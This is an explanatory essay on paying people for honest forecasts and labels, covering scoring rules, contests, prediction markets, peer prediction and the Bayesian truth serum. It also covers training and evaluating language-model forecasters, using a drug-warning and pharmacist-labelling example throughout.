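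A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their true belief. Meteorologists developed such rules in the 1950s, according to Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. The best known is the Brier score:

`Loss = (p − x)²`

Here `p` is the reported probability, and `x` is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is `q` expects this loss:

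`q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²`

The forecaster can't change the term `q(1 − q)`, which reflects how uncertain the event is. `(p − q)²` is the squared distance between the report and the belief, and it is zero only when they are equal.

Under the logarithmic rule, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The expected loss is `−[q·log(p) + (1 − q)·log(1 − p)]`, the same formula used to train a model to match a pharmacist's probability. The slope of the expected loss with respect to `p` is `(1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p`. This is negative when `p` is below `q` and positive when `p` is above it, so the expected loss is again lowest at `p = q`.

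| Report from someone who believes 70% | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss | Expected linear payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | $0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | $0.58 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | $0.66 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Infinite | $0.70 |

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and they can rank the same forecasters differently. For drug safety, the choice of rule matters most for rare dangers. Reporting 1% for an event with a 5% chance adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier loss, the same as reporting 54% for an event with a 50% chance. Under the logarithmic rule, the first error adds 13 times as much expected loss as the second. A developer that cares about rare dangers should therefore prefer the logarithmic rule, but should accept only forecasts between, say, 1% and 99%, because one forecast of 0% for something that happens would produce an infinite loss.

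### Making the research worth doing

Under a proper scoring rule, a pharmacist does best by reporting an honest forecast, but that forecast may still be a guess. Suppose the regulator adds warnings for 20% of the drug pairs on a list, and ten minutes of research predicts each result with 90% accuracy, whether or not a warning follows. A pharmacist who does the research should report 69% for the pairs that look likely to get a warning and 3% for the rest, for an average Brier loss of 0.075. A pharmacist who does no research and reports 20% every time has an average loss of 0.160. If the research costs $10, it is worth doing only if the developer pays more than about $117 per point of Brier score, because it lowers the loss by 0.085.

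The developer can pay only for improvement over a constant forecast of 20%, instead of paying $117 for every good forecast. The pharmacist can't affect the constant forecast's score, so honesty is still the best choice. Over 100 pairs, the careful pharmacist earns about $1,000 on average, enough to pay for the work, and the one who reports 20% every time earns nothing. The pay for a single confident mistake is negative, but the total for 100 pairs will rarely be negative if the outcomes are independent.

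However, small lies are cheap. With the same multiplier, a pharmacist who shades a forecast by ten percentage points loses only $1.17 on average.

### Risk aversion and lottery payments

The calculations so far assume that forecasters care only about their average pay. Suppose the developer pays $100 × (1 − Brier loss). A pharmacist who believes 70% and reports it gets $91 if the warning appears and $51 if it doesn't, for an average of $79. Reporting 50% guarantees $75. Someone who dislikes risk may give up the extra $4 for certainty, and someone who dislikes it less may report 65%.

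Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, proposed paying forecasters with lottery tickets. The forecaster wins a fixed prize if the loss is smaller than a random number. If that number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of winning is one minus the loss. An honest report gives the best chance of winning, which anyone who wants the prize should prefer, whatever their attitude to risk.

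Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether this works on people. They showed students at the University of Pittsburgh, on screen, the probability that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that probability for a chance to win $8. The task required no expertise. All the students read that accurate reporting would give them the best chance of winning. Each version of the experiment had about 60 students, and the versions differed in how much more the students learned about the payment.

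| What students learned about the payment | False reports | False reports when the probability wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy paid best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Their exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Their exact chances, plus a calculator that combined them | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Explaining the incentives nearly doubled the false reports, and most of the extra ones moved toward 50%. The numbers on the screen help explain this. When the probability of red was 80%, an honest report gave a 96% chance of the prize if the urn was red and 36% if it was blue. A report of 70% changed those chances to 91% and 51%. That looks better to anyone who doesn't weigh the two cases by their probabilities, though it lowers the overall chance of winning slightly, from 84% to 83%. The students' attitudes to risk did not predict who moved their reports toward 50%.

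*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the pull toward 50%, but it reanalyzed the same data. The stakes were also small, and a pharmacist who forecasts for a living has more reason to work out the best strategy. Still, if experts' forecasts do lean toward 50%, a model trained on them will learn the same bias.

Danz and colleagues' result suggests telling pharmacists that honest reports pay best and giving the formula only to those who ask. Only one of the 60 students who received no details asked for them. But this may not work for long. In another version, students began without details but saw their chances of winning after each round, and false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. A pharmacist will learn from monthly payment statements in the same way, so the developer should also offer a calculator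 and some practice.

### Contests with one prize

Most real forecasting schemes are contests. One large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is easier to pay out. It also changes forecasters' incentives, because only the best score wins.

Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two competing forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which he thinks has a 20% chance. If he instead reports more than 90%, he wins if the event happens, which he thinks has an 80% chance. People use this kind of strategy in real contests. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games told the organizers that he had modeled what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

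Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best for everyone if it picks the winner without any randomness. Their repair is a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds:

`Chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)`

Each of the `n` forecasters can be given a score of one minus their Brier loss. In the example, the forecaster who believes the probability is 80% now has a 50.5% chance of winning by honestly reporting 80% and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%.

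Those figures also show the drawback of the contest, since skill hardly affects who wins. With many questions, the organizer can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the outcomes are independent, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows. But if two forecasters' average Brier losses differ by 0.02, the better one needs about 6,800 questions to win 95% of the time. A developer that wants honest forecasts from pharmacists would do better to pay each of them by score than to hold a contest.

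### How forecasting platforms distort forecasts

Public forecasting platforms hold millions of forecasts that a developer could scrape instead of paying for new ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) gives several reasons to be careful with these forecasts.

Forecasters can improve their average scores by choosing easy questions. Someone with an average Brier loss of 0.09 can expect to worsen it by answering any question whose probability is between 10% and 90%, even if they know the probability exactly. On platforms that reward answering many questions, forecasters can do well by copying the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen, one of whom ranked in the top 50 on the forecasting site Metaculus, thought that a new user could reach the top 100 within months by entering the community's median forecast on every question.

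Competition also discourages people from explaining their forecasts, and developers would want those explanations for training. Eight of Metaculus's ten highest-ranked users commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they forecast, and one top forecaster reported commenting less after realizing that it helped rivals.

Good Judgment Open, a forecasting platform, gave people a reason to exaggerate some early forecasts because it averaged each forecaster's score over the life of a question. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year. If the event happens, a forecaster's score depends entirely on those two weeks. If it doesn't, they are only 2 weeks out of 52, so an early forecast that was much too high barely hurts the score. Someone who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 74% for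 the first two weeks. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that many people did this consciously, but they found a question about Thailand's prime minister on which early forecasts were too high in this way.

A developer that pays its own forecasters can avoid most of these problems by assigning the questions, hiding other people's forecasts from each pharmacist until they have submitted their own, and scoring each forecast separately.

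### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders usually buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. The economist Robin Hanson showed how to build such a market from a scoring rule. Each trader replaces the current probability with a new one. When the outcome is known, the trader receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the one it replaced.

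Suppose the developer opens a market on the drug warning at 50%, using the logarithmic rule multiplied by $100. One pharmacist moves the probability to 70%, and will gain $34 if the warning appears or lose $51 if it doesn't. A second pharmacist raises it to 80%, and will gain $13 or lose $41. If the warning appears, the developer pays $47 in total, the same as if one person had moved the probability from 50% to 80%. The scores in between cancel out, so the developer never pays more than $69, however many people trade.

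This arrangement solves the copying problem, because a trader who leaves the probability unchanged earns nothing. It also lets each pharmacist build on what the others know. But it guarantees honesty only from people who trade once, because someone who plans to trade again can profit by misleading the others first. Sempere and Lawsen describe a dubious 2017 poll that showed the singer Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator. The poll lowered the price of a bet on the senator from 78 cents to as low as 63 on the betting site PredictIt, though the pollsters may have wanted attention more than profit. Markets also need people who are willing to lose money, and they usually don't record traders' reasoning. Paying by score is simpler for three pharmacists and a list of drug pairs.

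### What a model can learn from a forecast

A forecast gives the developer up to three things to train on.

| Training target | When it is available | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human's probability | Immediately | Shows how uncertain the event seemed | Includes human errors and distorted incentives |
| The written reasoning | Immediately | Exists even if the outcome is decades away | Most forecasters don't write it down, and it can sound good but be wrong |
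| The outcome | After the event | Doesn't depend on anyone's opinion | Depends partly on luck |

Luck can hide a difference in skill over many questions. Suppose every question has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster always reports 70% while another always reports 60%. It takes about 230 questions before the better forecaster is 95% likely to have the better total score. If an expert's forecast of 70% is accurate, it gives a model the same information after one question. But if the expert is biased, collecting more of the expert's forecasts won't reveal the bias, whereas collecting enough outcomes will.

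Ought's original plan for Elicit was based on written reasoning. Such reasoning is less appealing now because models produce plenty of their own, and outcomes can help select the best of it.

### Fine-tuning on forecasts that beat the crowd

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early and influential attempt to use outcomes and human probabilities together in training a model. The team collected questions from five forecasting platforms and had GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 read news articles about each question, write out their reasoning and give a probability. This produced 73,632 pieces of reasoning, from which the team selected training examples in three steps.

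1. They kept a forecast only if its Brier loss was lower than that of the human crowd on the same question.
2. They discarded it if it was more than 15 percentage points away from the crowd's forecast.
3. They averaged the model's probability with the crowd's, and used the result as the number for the model to learn.

The second and third steps were meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose the crowd says 70% and the event happens. A forecast of 99% easily beats the crowd, even if 70% was the right number. If the developer trained on every forecast that beat the crowd, the model would learn to make extreme forecasts. With these steps, the developer keeps only forecasts up to 85% and turns a forecast of 80% into a target of 75%.

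This left 13,253 examples, and the team fine-tuned GPT-4 on the most recent 6,000. The full system had a Brier loss of 0.179 on new questions, compared with 0.149 for the crowd. Removing the fine-tuning raised the loss to 0.186, and removing the news articles as well raised it to 0.206, so giving the model news helped much more than training it. A weighted average of the system's and the crowd's forecasts scored 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone.

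People supplied only numbers to this training data, and the models wrote all the reasoning. The crowd's numbers kept the model from learning from lucky guesses, but they also limited how far it could depart from human opinion. If a model was right and the crowd was wrong by 30 points, the second step would have discarded the model's forecast.

### Training on outcomes from the news

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used no human forecasts. One language model wrote up to three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles. One question, for example, was who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. A second model rejected questions that were unclear, that the article didn't answer, or that gave away the answer. This left about 52,000 questions (7%), nearly 14 times the number in Halawi and colleagues' training set.

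Chandak and colleagues asked for names and places because yes-or-no questions make poor training signals. A model with bad reasoning can get half of those right. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. For each question, the model gave an answer and the probability that it was correct, and received this reward:

`Reward = a + 2aq − q²`

Here `a` is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and `q` is the model's stated probability. The terms `2aq − q²` are a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, and the first `a` is a bonus for a correct answer. If the answer's true chance of being correct is `r`, the expected reward is `r + r² − (q − r)²`, which is still highest when the model states the true chance.

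The bonus matters on hard questions. Without it, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with a probability of 0%. With the bonus, the expected reward is 0.11. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model without the bonus, it answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding the bonus reduced that to about 4%. When they rewarded only correct answers and ignored the probabilities, the model became so overconfident that it scored worse than if it had put 0% on every answer.

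On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model about 15 times its size. Its calibration, the match between its stated probabilities and how often it was right, also improved on tests unrelated to forecasting. The comparisons did not include human forecasters, and the questions covered only events that newspapers report. Even so, a developer that wants a model that is generally better at forecasting can now get tens of thousands of training questions without paying human forecasters.

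Drug warnings are harder to train on because there are far fewer of them. A regulator's archive might provide thousands of past decisions, but a model trained on the archive may have memorized the answers. Only decisions made after the model's training text ends are useful, and there may be just a few hundred of those. The developer could first train the model to forecast general news, then use the recent drug decisions to test whether that skill carries over.

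### Information that leaks from the future

Training a model to forecast past events works only if it can't see how they turned out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily the outcomes can leak to the model.

Search engines are the most obvious source of leaked information about later events. Most let users limit results to pages from before a certain date, but websites often update pages without changing their dates. Paleka and colleagues searched for the group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, limiting results to the months before the announcement. One page dated January mentioned the prize. Similarly, a model forecasting whether a drug will get a new warning could find a leaflet with an earlier date that already includes it. The order of results can also reveal later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before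 December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the pandemic began.

The choice of questions can also give the answer away. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known by 2025 only if she had died. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had this flaw. Researchers can avoid it by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been known by the time of the test.

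Small leaks can matter when results are close. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews a system called AIA Forecaster, which had a Brier loss of 0.108 on past questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters, the Good Judgment Project's name for the top 2% of its participants. The system's builders found leaks in 1.65% of its search results, and a single leaked article can reveal the answer to a question.

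Leaks do more harm in training than in testing because the model learns to look for them. More than 40% of the questions Chandak and colleagues had selected gave away the answer in their wording. Training on 30,000 questions without removing such leaks made the model worse at forecasting, while training on a third as many carefully filtered questions made it better. The team also replaced online search with a fixed news archive and withheld news from the month before each answer was due.

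Another leak has no easy fix. Training a model on who won an election also gives it information about every later event that the election affected. A developer can present the questions in date order, but Paleka and colleagues point out that this only teaches the model to predict the near future.

### Models and expert forecasters in late 2026

Models are quickly catching up with expert forecasters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that the best models beat the human crowd on 464 Metaculus questions but did significantly worse than experts. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier loss of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

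The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks people and AI systems about events that haven't happened yet. By July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms. In April, the superforecasters had led the nearest AI on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8.

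Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports objections from superforecasters who took part. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to compare performance on different questions by adjusting for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sports or financial data, where quick access to numbers helps more than judgment. When an organization tests many systems, one of them will eventually beat the humans by luck. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells human forecasts, but the objections are reasonable, and the institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of superforecasts for the fall.

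Metaculus ran a more direct comparison from January to April 2026. Ten professional forecasters and the best bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast. The bot team scored −1.25, where zero means equal to the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but those bots ran on models that developers have since replaced. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander estimated in July that the best systems would match the very best people in about six months.

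AI systems have had more trouble beating markets. ForecastBench gives each entrant the current market price for its market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that by August 11, 442 entrants had done worse than that price and none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters hadn't either. A system can therefore rank alongside the best humans on these questions just by repeating the price. Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring how much a forecaster improves on the crowd, which would show whether a model adds anything of its own.

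### What human forecasts still add

For ordinary questions that will have an answer within months, a developer now has little reason to buy human forecasts as training data. It can train on the outcomes for free, and a good model forecasts about as well as an expert for much less money. Human forecasts are still useful for comparing models with people. The arguments about ForecastBench continue partly because its human forecasts are two years old, and a developer that wants to know whether its model predicts drug warnings better than pharmacists do needs forecasts from pharmacists.

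The case for paying people is stronger for long-range questions. The outcome won't be known in time to train a model on whether a drug will still be in common use in 2036, and success on questions about next month doesn't establish skill at ten-year forecasts. But the usual incentives are weaker too. At an interest rate of 5%, a bonus of $100 in ten years is worth $61 today, and the pharmacist may doubt that the developer will still exist. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster who expected a lot of points if a question resolved yes, and didn't care about a no that would take five years to arrive. The developer can ask about milestones that arrive sooner, such as whether a competing drug wins approval next year, and pay for those forecasts by score. However, accurate forecasts of the milestones are only indirect evidence that the ten-year forecast is good.

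For such questions, the reasoning may be more useful than the number. If a pharmacist writes that a drug will probably disappear because a safer one loses its patent in 2031, other experts can check the date and judge the argument now. A model can learn to make the same kind of argument about other drugs. Human reasoning is also useful when models tend to make the same mistakes, since training a model on its own best answers won't add a consideration that none of its answers include.

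A scoring rule can't determine payment for answers to questions that never resolve, such as whether a patient would have bled if a chatbot had given different advice.

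## Paying for honest answers when no answer can be checked

A developer can show a chatbot's answer to two pharmacists and base their pay on how their labels compare, even if no one will ever be able to verify whether the answer was safe.

### Payment for agreement

The simplest scheme pays both pharmacists when their labels match. In a 2004 computer game by Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, two strangers described the same image and scored when their words matched. The game gave AI researchers labeled images very cheaply. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 schemes for paying for unverifiable answers, and the game is the earliest of them.

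Suppose two careful pharmacists are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), for a total of 82%. Two pharmacists who always click "safe" without checking anything agree 100% of the time.

A pharmacist who is paid for matching a colleague's answers may be tempted to skip the work even when the colleague is careful. A careful pharmacist clicks "safe" on 74% of the answers, so one who always clicks "safe" matches 74% of the time. Careful work raises the match rate by only eight percentage points, so it is worth the ten minutes it takes only if each match pays more than $125.

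Payment for agreement also discourages people from using knowledge that others lack. Lehmann gives the example of someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx but types "lynx", because few others will know the species. A pharmacist who has read about a newly reported drug interaction, and expects most colleagues to have missed it, likewise earns more by clicking "safe", so the developer loses the labels it most needs.

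### The original peer prediction scheme

Peer prediction schemes pay a person according to how their answer relates to other people's, so they don't need a known correct answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published the first one in 2005. Under their scheme, the buyer converts each person's answer into a forecast of what another person will answer, then uses a proper scoring rule to set the payment for that forecast.

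The developer has to know in advance that 20% of the answers are unsafe and that pharmacists are 90% accurate. It can then calculate that a pharmacist who finds an answer unsafe should expect a colleague to say "unsafe" 65% of the time, while one who finds it safe should expect this 12% of the time. If the developer pays one dollar minus the Brier loss on those forecasts, the payments are as follows.

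| Pharmacist's label | Colleague says "unsafe" | Colleague says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | $0.88 | $0.57 |
| "Safe" | $0.23 | $0.99 |

When their colleague answers honestly, a pharmacist who finds the answer unsafe earns 77 cents on average by saying so and 49 cents by saying "safe". One who finds it safe earns 89 cents by saying so and 61 cents by saying "unsafe". Game theorists call honesty by both an equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

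*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) identifies two main obstacles to using the scheme. The buyer must know how common each answer is, and other equilibria may pay at least as much as honesty. In the pharmacists' case, two who work carefully average 86 cents per answer, while two who always click "safe" get almost 99 cents and two who always click "unsafe" get 88.

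### Subtracting agreement on unrelated answers

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, removed the reward for blind agreement. Their scheme gives each pharmacist a point for agreeing with a colleague about the same answer, and takes a point away if the pharmacist's label on a second answer matches the colleague's label on a third. The second and third answers are unrelated, so a match between those labels reflects only how often each person uses each label.

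Two careful pharmacists agree about the same answer 82% of the time. On two different answers, both say "safe" with probability 0.74² and both say "unsafe" with probability 0.26². Their average score is therefore:

`0.82 − (0.74² + 0.26²) = 0.82 − 0.615 = 0.205`

| What the two pharmacists do | Agreement on the same answer | Agreement on different answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work carefully | 82% | 61.5% | 0.205 |
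| One works carefully, one always says "safe" | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Both always say "safe" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both say "unsafe" at random 26% of the time | 61.5% | 61.5% | 0 |

Someone who ignores the answers scores zero on average, whatever the colleague does. If the developer multiplies the scores by $49, a careful pharmacist averages just over $10 per answer, enough to pay for the ten minutes. Creating the same incentive by paying for plain agreement would cost more than $100 per answer.

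The average score is `2 × (2a − 1)² × u × (1 − u)`, where `a` is the pharmacists' accuracy and `u` is the share of unsafe answers. (Dasgupta and Ghosh's simplified version omits the leading factor of 2, though their longer formula implies it.) The average score shrinks as unsafe answers become rarer. If only 1% of the answers were unsafe, the developer would need a multiplier of about $790, and a pharmacist could gain or lose that much on a single answer.

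Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. The proof assumes that the pharmacists can't tell one chatbot answer from another before reading them, and don't know who else will see each one. It also assumes that they make their mistakes independently, are right more than half the time when they try, and care only about their average pay minus the cost of their effort. Finally, it assumes that a pharmacist who makes no effort learns nothing about the answer, which becomes important when people can take shortcuts.

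Even if all this holds, each pharmacist's pay depends on a colleague's diligence. If the colleague works carefully on half the answers and clicks "safe" on the rest, a fully careful pharmacist scores only 0.102. At $49 a point, that is $5 for $10 of work, so the pharmacist would do better to stop trying. A partial remedy is to give each answer some chance, however small, of going to a trusted person who will judge it honestly and better than chance. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, this makes careful work essentially the only equilibrium.

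### Labels with more than two values

The scheme can reward dishonesty when there are more than two labels. Suppose pharmacists can also choose "caution", and two of them often split between "caution" and "unsafe" on the same answer. They would match more often if both reported "unsafe" whenever they believed "caution" was right.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, fixed this with a scheme called correlated agreement. The buyer first calculates, for every pair of labels `i` and `j`:

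`Δ_ij = P(i, j) − P(i) × P(j)`

`P(i, j)` is the chance that one person labels an answer `i` and the other labels it `j`, while `P(i)` and `P(j)` are how often people use those labels overall. A positive `Δ` means the two labels occur together more often than they would by chance. These are the values for an invented set of answers about drugs.

| | Safe | Caution | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | +0.140 | −0.052 | −0.088 |
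| **Caution** | −0.052 | +0.032 | +0.020 |
| **Unsafe** | −0.088 | +0.020 | +0.068 |

If only exact matches count, honest pharmacists score 0.240, the sum of the diagonal of `Δ`. They can raise their score to 0.280 by reporting "unsafe" whenever their judgment is "caution". Correlated agreement counts every pair of answers with a positive `Δ` as a match, including "caution" and "unsafe", so honest pharmacists score 0.280 without merging the two answers.

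However, pharmacists who do merge the labels also score 0.280. Shnayder and colleagues guarantee only that no strategy pays more than honesty and that ignoring the answers pays less than honesty. They argue that this is enough, since a person who has already done the work has no reason to misreport what they found.

The problem is common in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer grades from 17 online courses and found that Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme would have been safe from merging on about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and on none with more than three. With enough reports, the buyer can estimate the signs of `Δ` and doesn't need to know them in advance. To stop people from influencing their own scoring, the buyer splits the items in half and uses each half to set the rules for the other.

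### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) asks each pharmacist two questions: whether the answer is safe, and what share of colleagues will say "unsafe". With two possible answers, a person who gives answer `k` receives this score:

`Score = ln(x_k / y_k) + α × [x_1·ln(p_1 / x_1) + x_2·ln(p_2 / x_2)]`

Here `x_k` is the share of people who gave answer `k`, and `y_k` is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The person's own predictions are `p_1` and `p_2`, and the positive number `α` sets the weight of the prediction. The part in brackets is a logarithmic score, which is highest when the predictions match the actual shares.

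The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% of pharmacists say "unsafe" when the group predicted 20%, that answer earns ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.405. "Safe" was less common than predicted, so it earns ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.134.

Rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted favors honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A pharmacist who finds an answer unsafe expects 65% of colleagues to agree, while those who find it safe expect only 12% to say "unsafe". The group's average prediction falls in between, so the first pharmacist expects "unsafe" to be more common than the group predicts. In a large group of honest pharmacists who are 90% accurate, this pharmacist scores an average of 0.23 for saying "unsafe" and −0.89 for saying "safe".

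The developer no longer needs to know how many answers are unsafe, but it needs many people to label each answer. Having 30 pharmacists label each of the 2,000 answers would cost $600,000 at $10 a label, though later versions work with as few as three people. The theory also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how common each answer is, but Lehmann notes that these beliefs often differ a lot in published datasets. As with the original peer prediction scheme, people can coordinate on dishonest answers that pay at least as well as honest ones.

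### What happened when people played for money

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online test of peer prediction. Workers on Mechanical Turk played a repeated game in which each privately saw one of two signals and then reported one. They could see what each combination of reports would pay, and they soon settled on uninformative reports that paid more than the truth. A control group that received a fixed payment each round reported more truthfully.

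Lehmann points out that the design made cheating easy because players had many rounds in which to learn to coordinate. Telling the truth also took no effort, so the fixed payment never had to motivate work. Shnayder and colleagues mention another 2014 experiment, by Faltings and colleagues, in which uninformative answers didn't seem to be a problem. Participants had many possible answers, which made it harder to coordinate on one. Still, the result of *Trick or Treat* is a warning to a developer who uses two labels and a stable team of pharmacists.

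The truth serum has done better. In experiments, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names they recognized from a list that included invented ones. People paid by the truth serum claimed to recognize fewer of the invented names than people paid a flat fee. In some versions, people also earned a small bonus for every name they claimed to recognize. The bonus led to many more false claims among people paid a flat fee, but hardly any more among those paid by the truth serum.

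Another of their experiments asked people how much of their earnings they would donate. People who had to give the money donated 44%, while those answering hypothetically said 77% without the truth serum and 47% with it. Barrage and Lee (2010) found a weaker effect when students voted on donating to a public good. The share in favor was 40% in a real vote, 81% in a hypothetical vote, and 66% in a hypothetical vote with the truth serum.

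Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) had laypeople judge the quality of online content under several pay schemes. The Bayesian truth serum made their judgments significantly more accurate than a proper scoring rule did, which is surprising because the scoring rule compared their answers with the truth.

In nearly all these experiments, researchers told people that honest answers would earn the most, but didn't explain the formula. Lehmann argues convincingly that this statement itself may have made people honest, whatever the formula was. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people received no such statement and saw only their scores, and they still made fewer false claims as the survey went on. That is better evidence for the formula, but it is only one experiment.

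A developer can truthfully tell pharmacists that honesty pays best under a proper scoring rule. Under the truth serum, honesty pays best only if the other pharmacists are honest and the theory's assumptions are right. In at least one study, honest people didn't earn the most. Pharmacists who label thousands of answers may discover that honesty doesn't always pay best and stop trusting the developer's claims.

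Only a few experiments have tested whether these schemes make people work harder. Lehmann describes one on peer betting, in which people bet on what others will answer. For example, the developer could sell a 40-cent ticket that pays a dollar times the share of colleagues who say "unsafe". A pharmacist who finds the answer unsafe expects the ticket to pay 65 cents and buys it, while one who finds it safe expects 12 cents and doesn't. In the experiment, people guessed which of two boxes was the right one, and could do extra unpaid work to draw a marble from the right box as a clue. They did the most work when the researchers paid for correct guesses, less under peer betting, and the least for a flat fee. The researchers had explained the payments in full, so the result is evidence that comparing people's answers can motivate effort.

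Lehmann concludes that nobody should use these schemes in science, policy or business yet. That seems right for most of them, because their advantage over a flat fee depends on people understanding rules that are hard to explain.

### Forecasts that resolve too late

Some of these schemes suit forecasts, even when the outcomes will come too late to affect anyone's pay. Karger and colleagues (2021) proposed reciprocal scoring, which pays a group of forecasters according to how close its median forecast is to another group's. They recruited 1,284 people online for ten forecasting tasks. One group got a flat fee, a second was paid according to a proper scoring rule, and a third was paid for predicting the forecasts of a team of superforecasters. The third group was significantly more accurate than the first and not significantly worse than the second. It also spent as much time and consulted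 as many sources as the second.

This is one of the most encouraging results for unverifiable questions, but using superforecasters made it easier to get. Ordinary people can reasonably assume that superforecasters know better than they do, so the best way to predict the superforecasters' answers is to look for the truth. Two groups of equally skilled pharmacists might instead predict each other's habits, and a pharmacist with unusual knowledge would again have a reason to leave it out of their answer.

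Choice-matching pairs a question whose answer can't be checked yet with one that can be checked soon. For example, the developer might ask pharmacists whether a drug will still be in common use in 2036 and how likely a competing drug is to win approval next year. The developer pays each pharmacist partly for the accuracy of their own approval forecast and partly for the average forecast score of everyone who gave the same answer about 2036. A pharmacist who thinks the old drug will fall out of common use expects colleagues who agree to make the best approval forecasts, and so expects to earn the most by answering the 2036 question honestly.

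Everyone has to believe that the answers to the two questions rise together. In a Warsaw study that paired willingness to pay for solar panels with spending on reforestation, only 54% of people thought the two rose together, and 25% thought the opposite.

### The case for spot checks

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) makes the most serious objection to peer prediction, which is that people can usually notice something about an item without effort and can coordinate their answers on that.

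Suppose a fifth of the questions mention warfarin, and the chatbot's answers to them are no more dangerous than the rest. Without reading the answers, two pharmacists click "unsafe" whenever a question mentions warfarin and "safe" otherwise. Their ratings always match when they rate the same answer, and match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time when they rate different ones. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme they score 0.32, compared with 0.205 for careful work.

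Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every scheme that uses only people's reports and doesn't rely on knowing how those reports should be distributed. Such a scheme can't distinguish the judgment the buyer wants from any other pattern that people share, so there will always be settings in which everyone is better off reporting a pattern that takes no effort.

One recommended method is spot-checking. With some probability, a trusted person judges the same item, and the buyer pays the expert for agreeing with that person. Otherwise the buyer pays a fixed amount. A spot check works like a gold question whose answer the buyer gets afterwards, and it makes careful work the expert's best choice whatever colleagues do.

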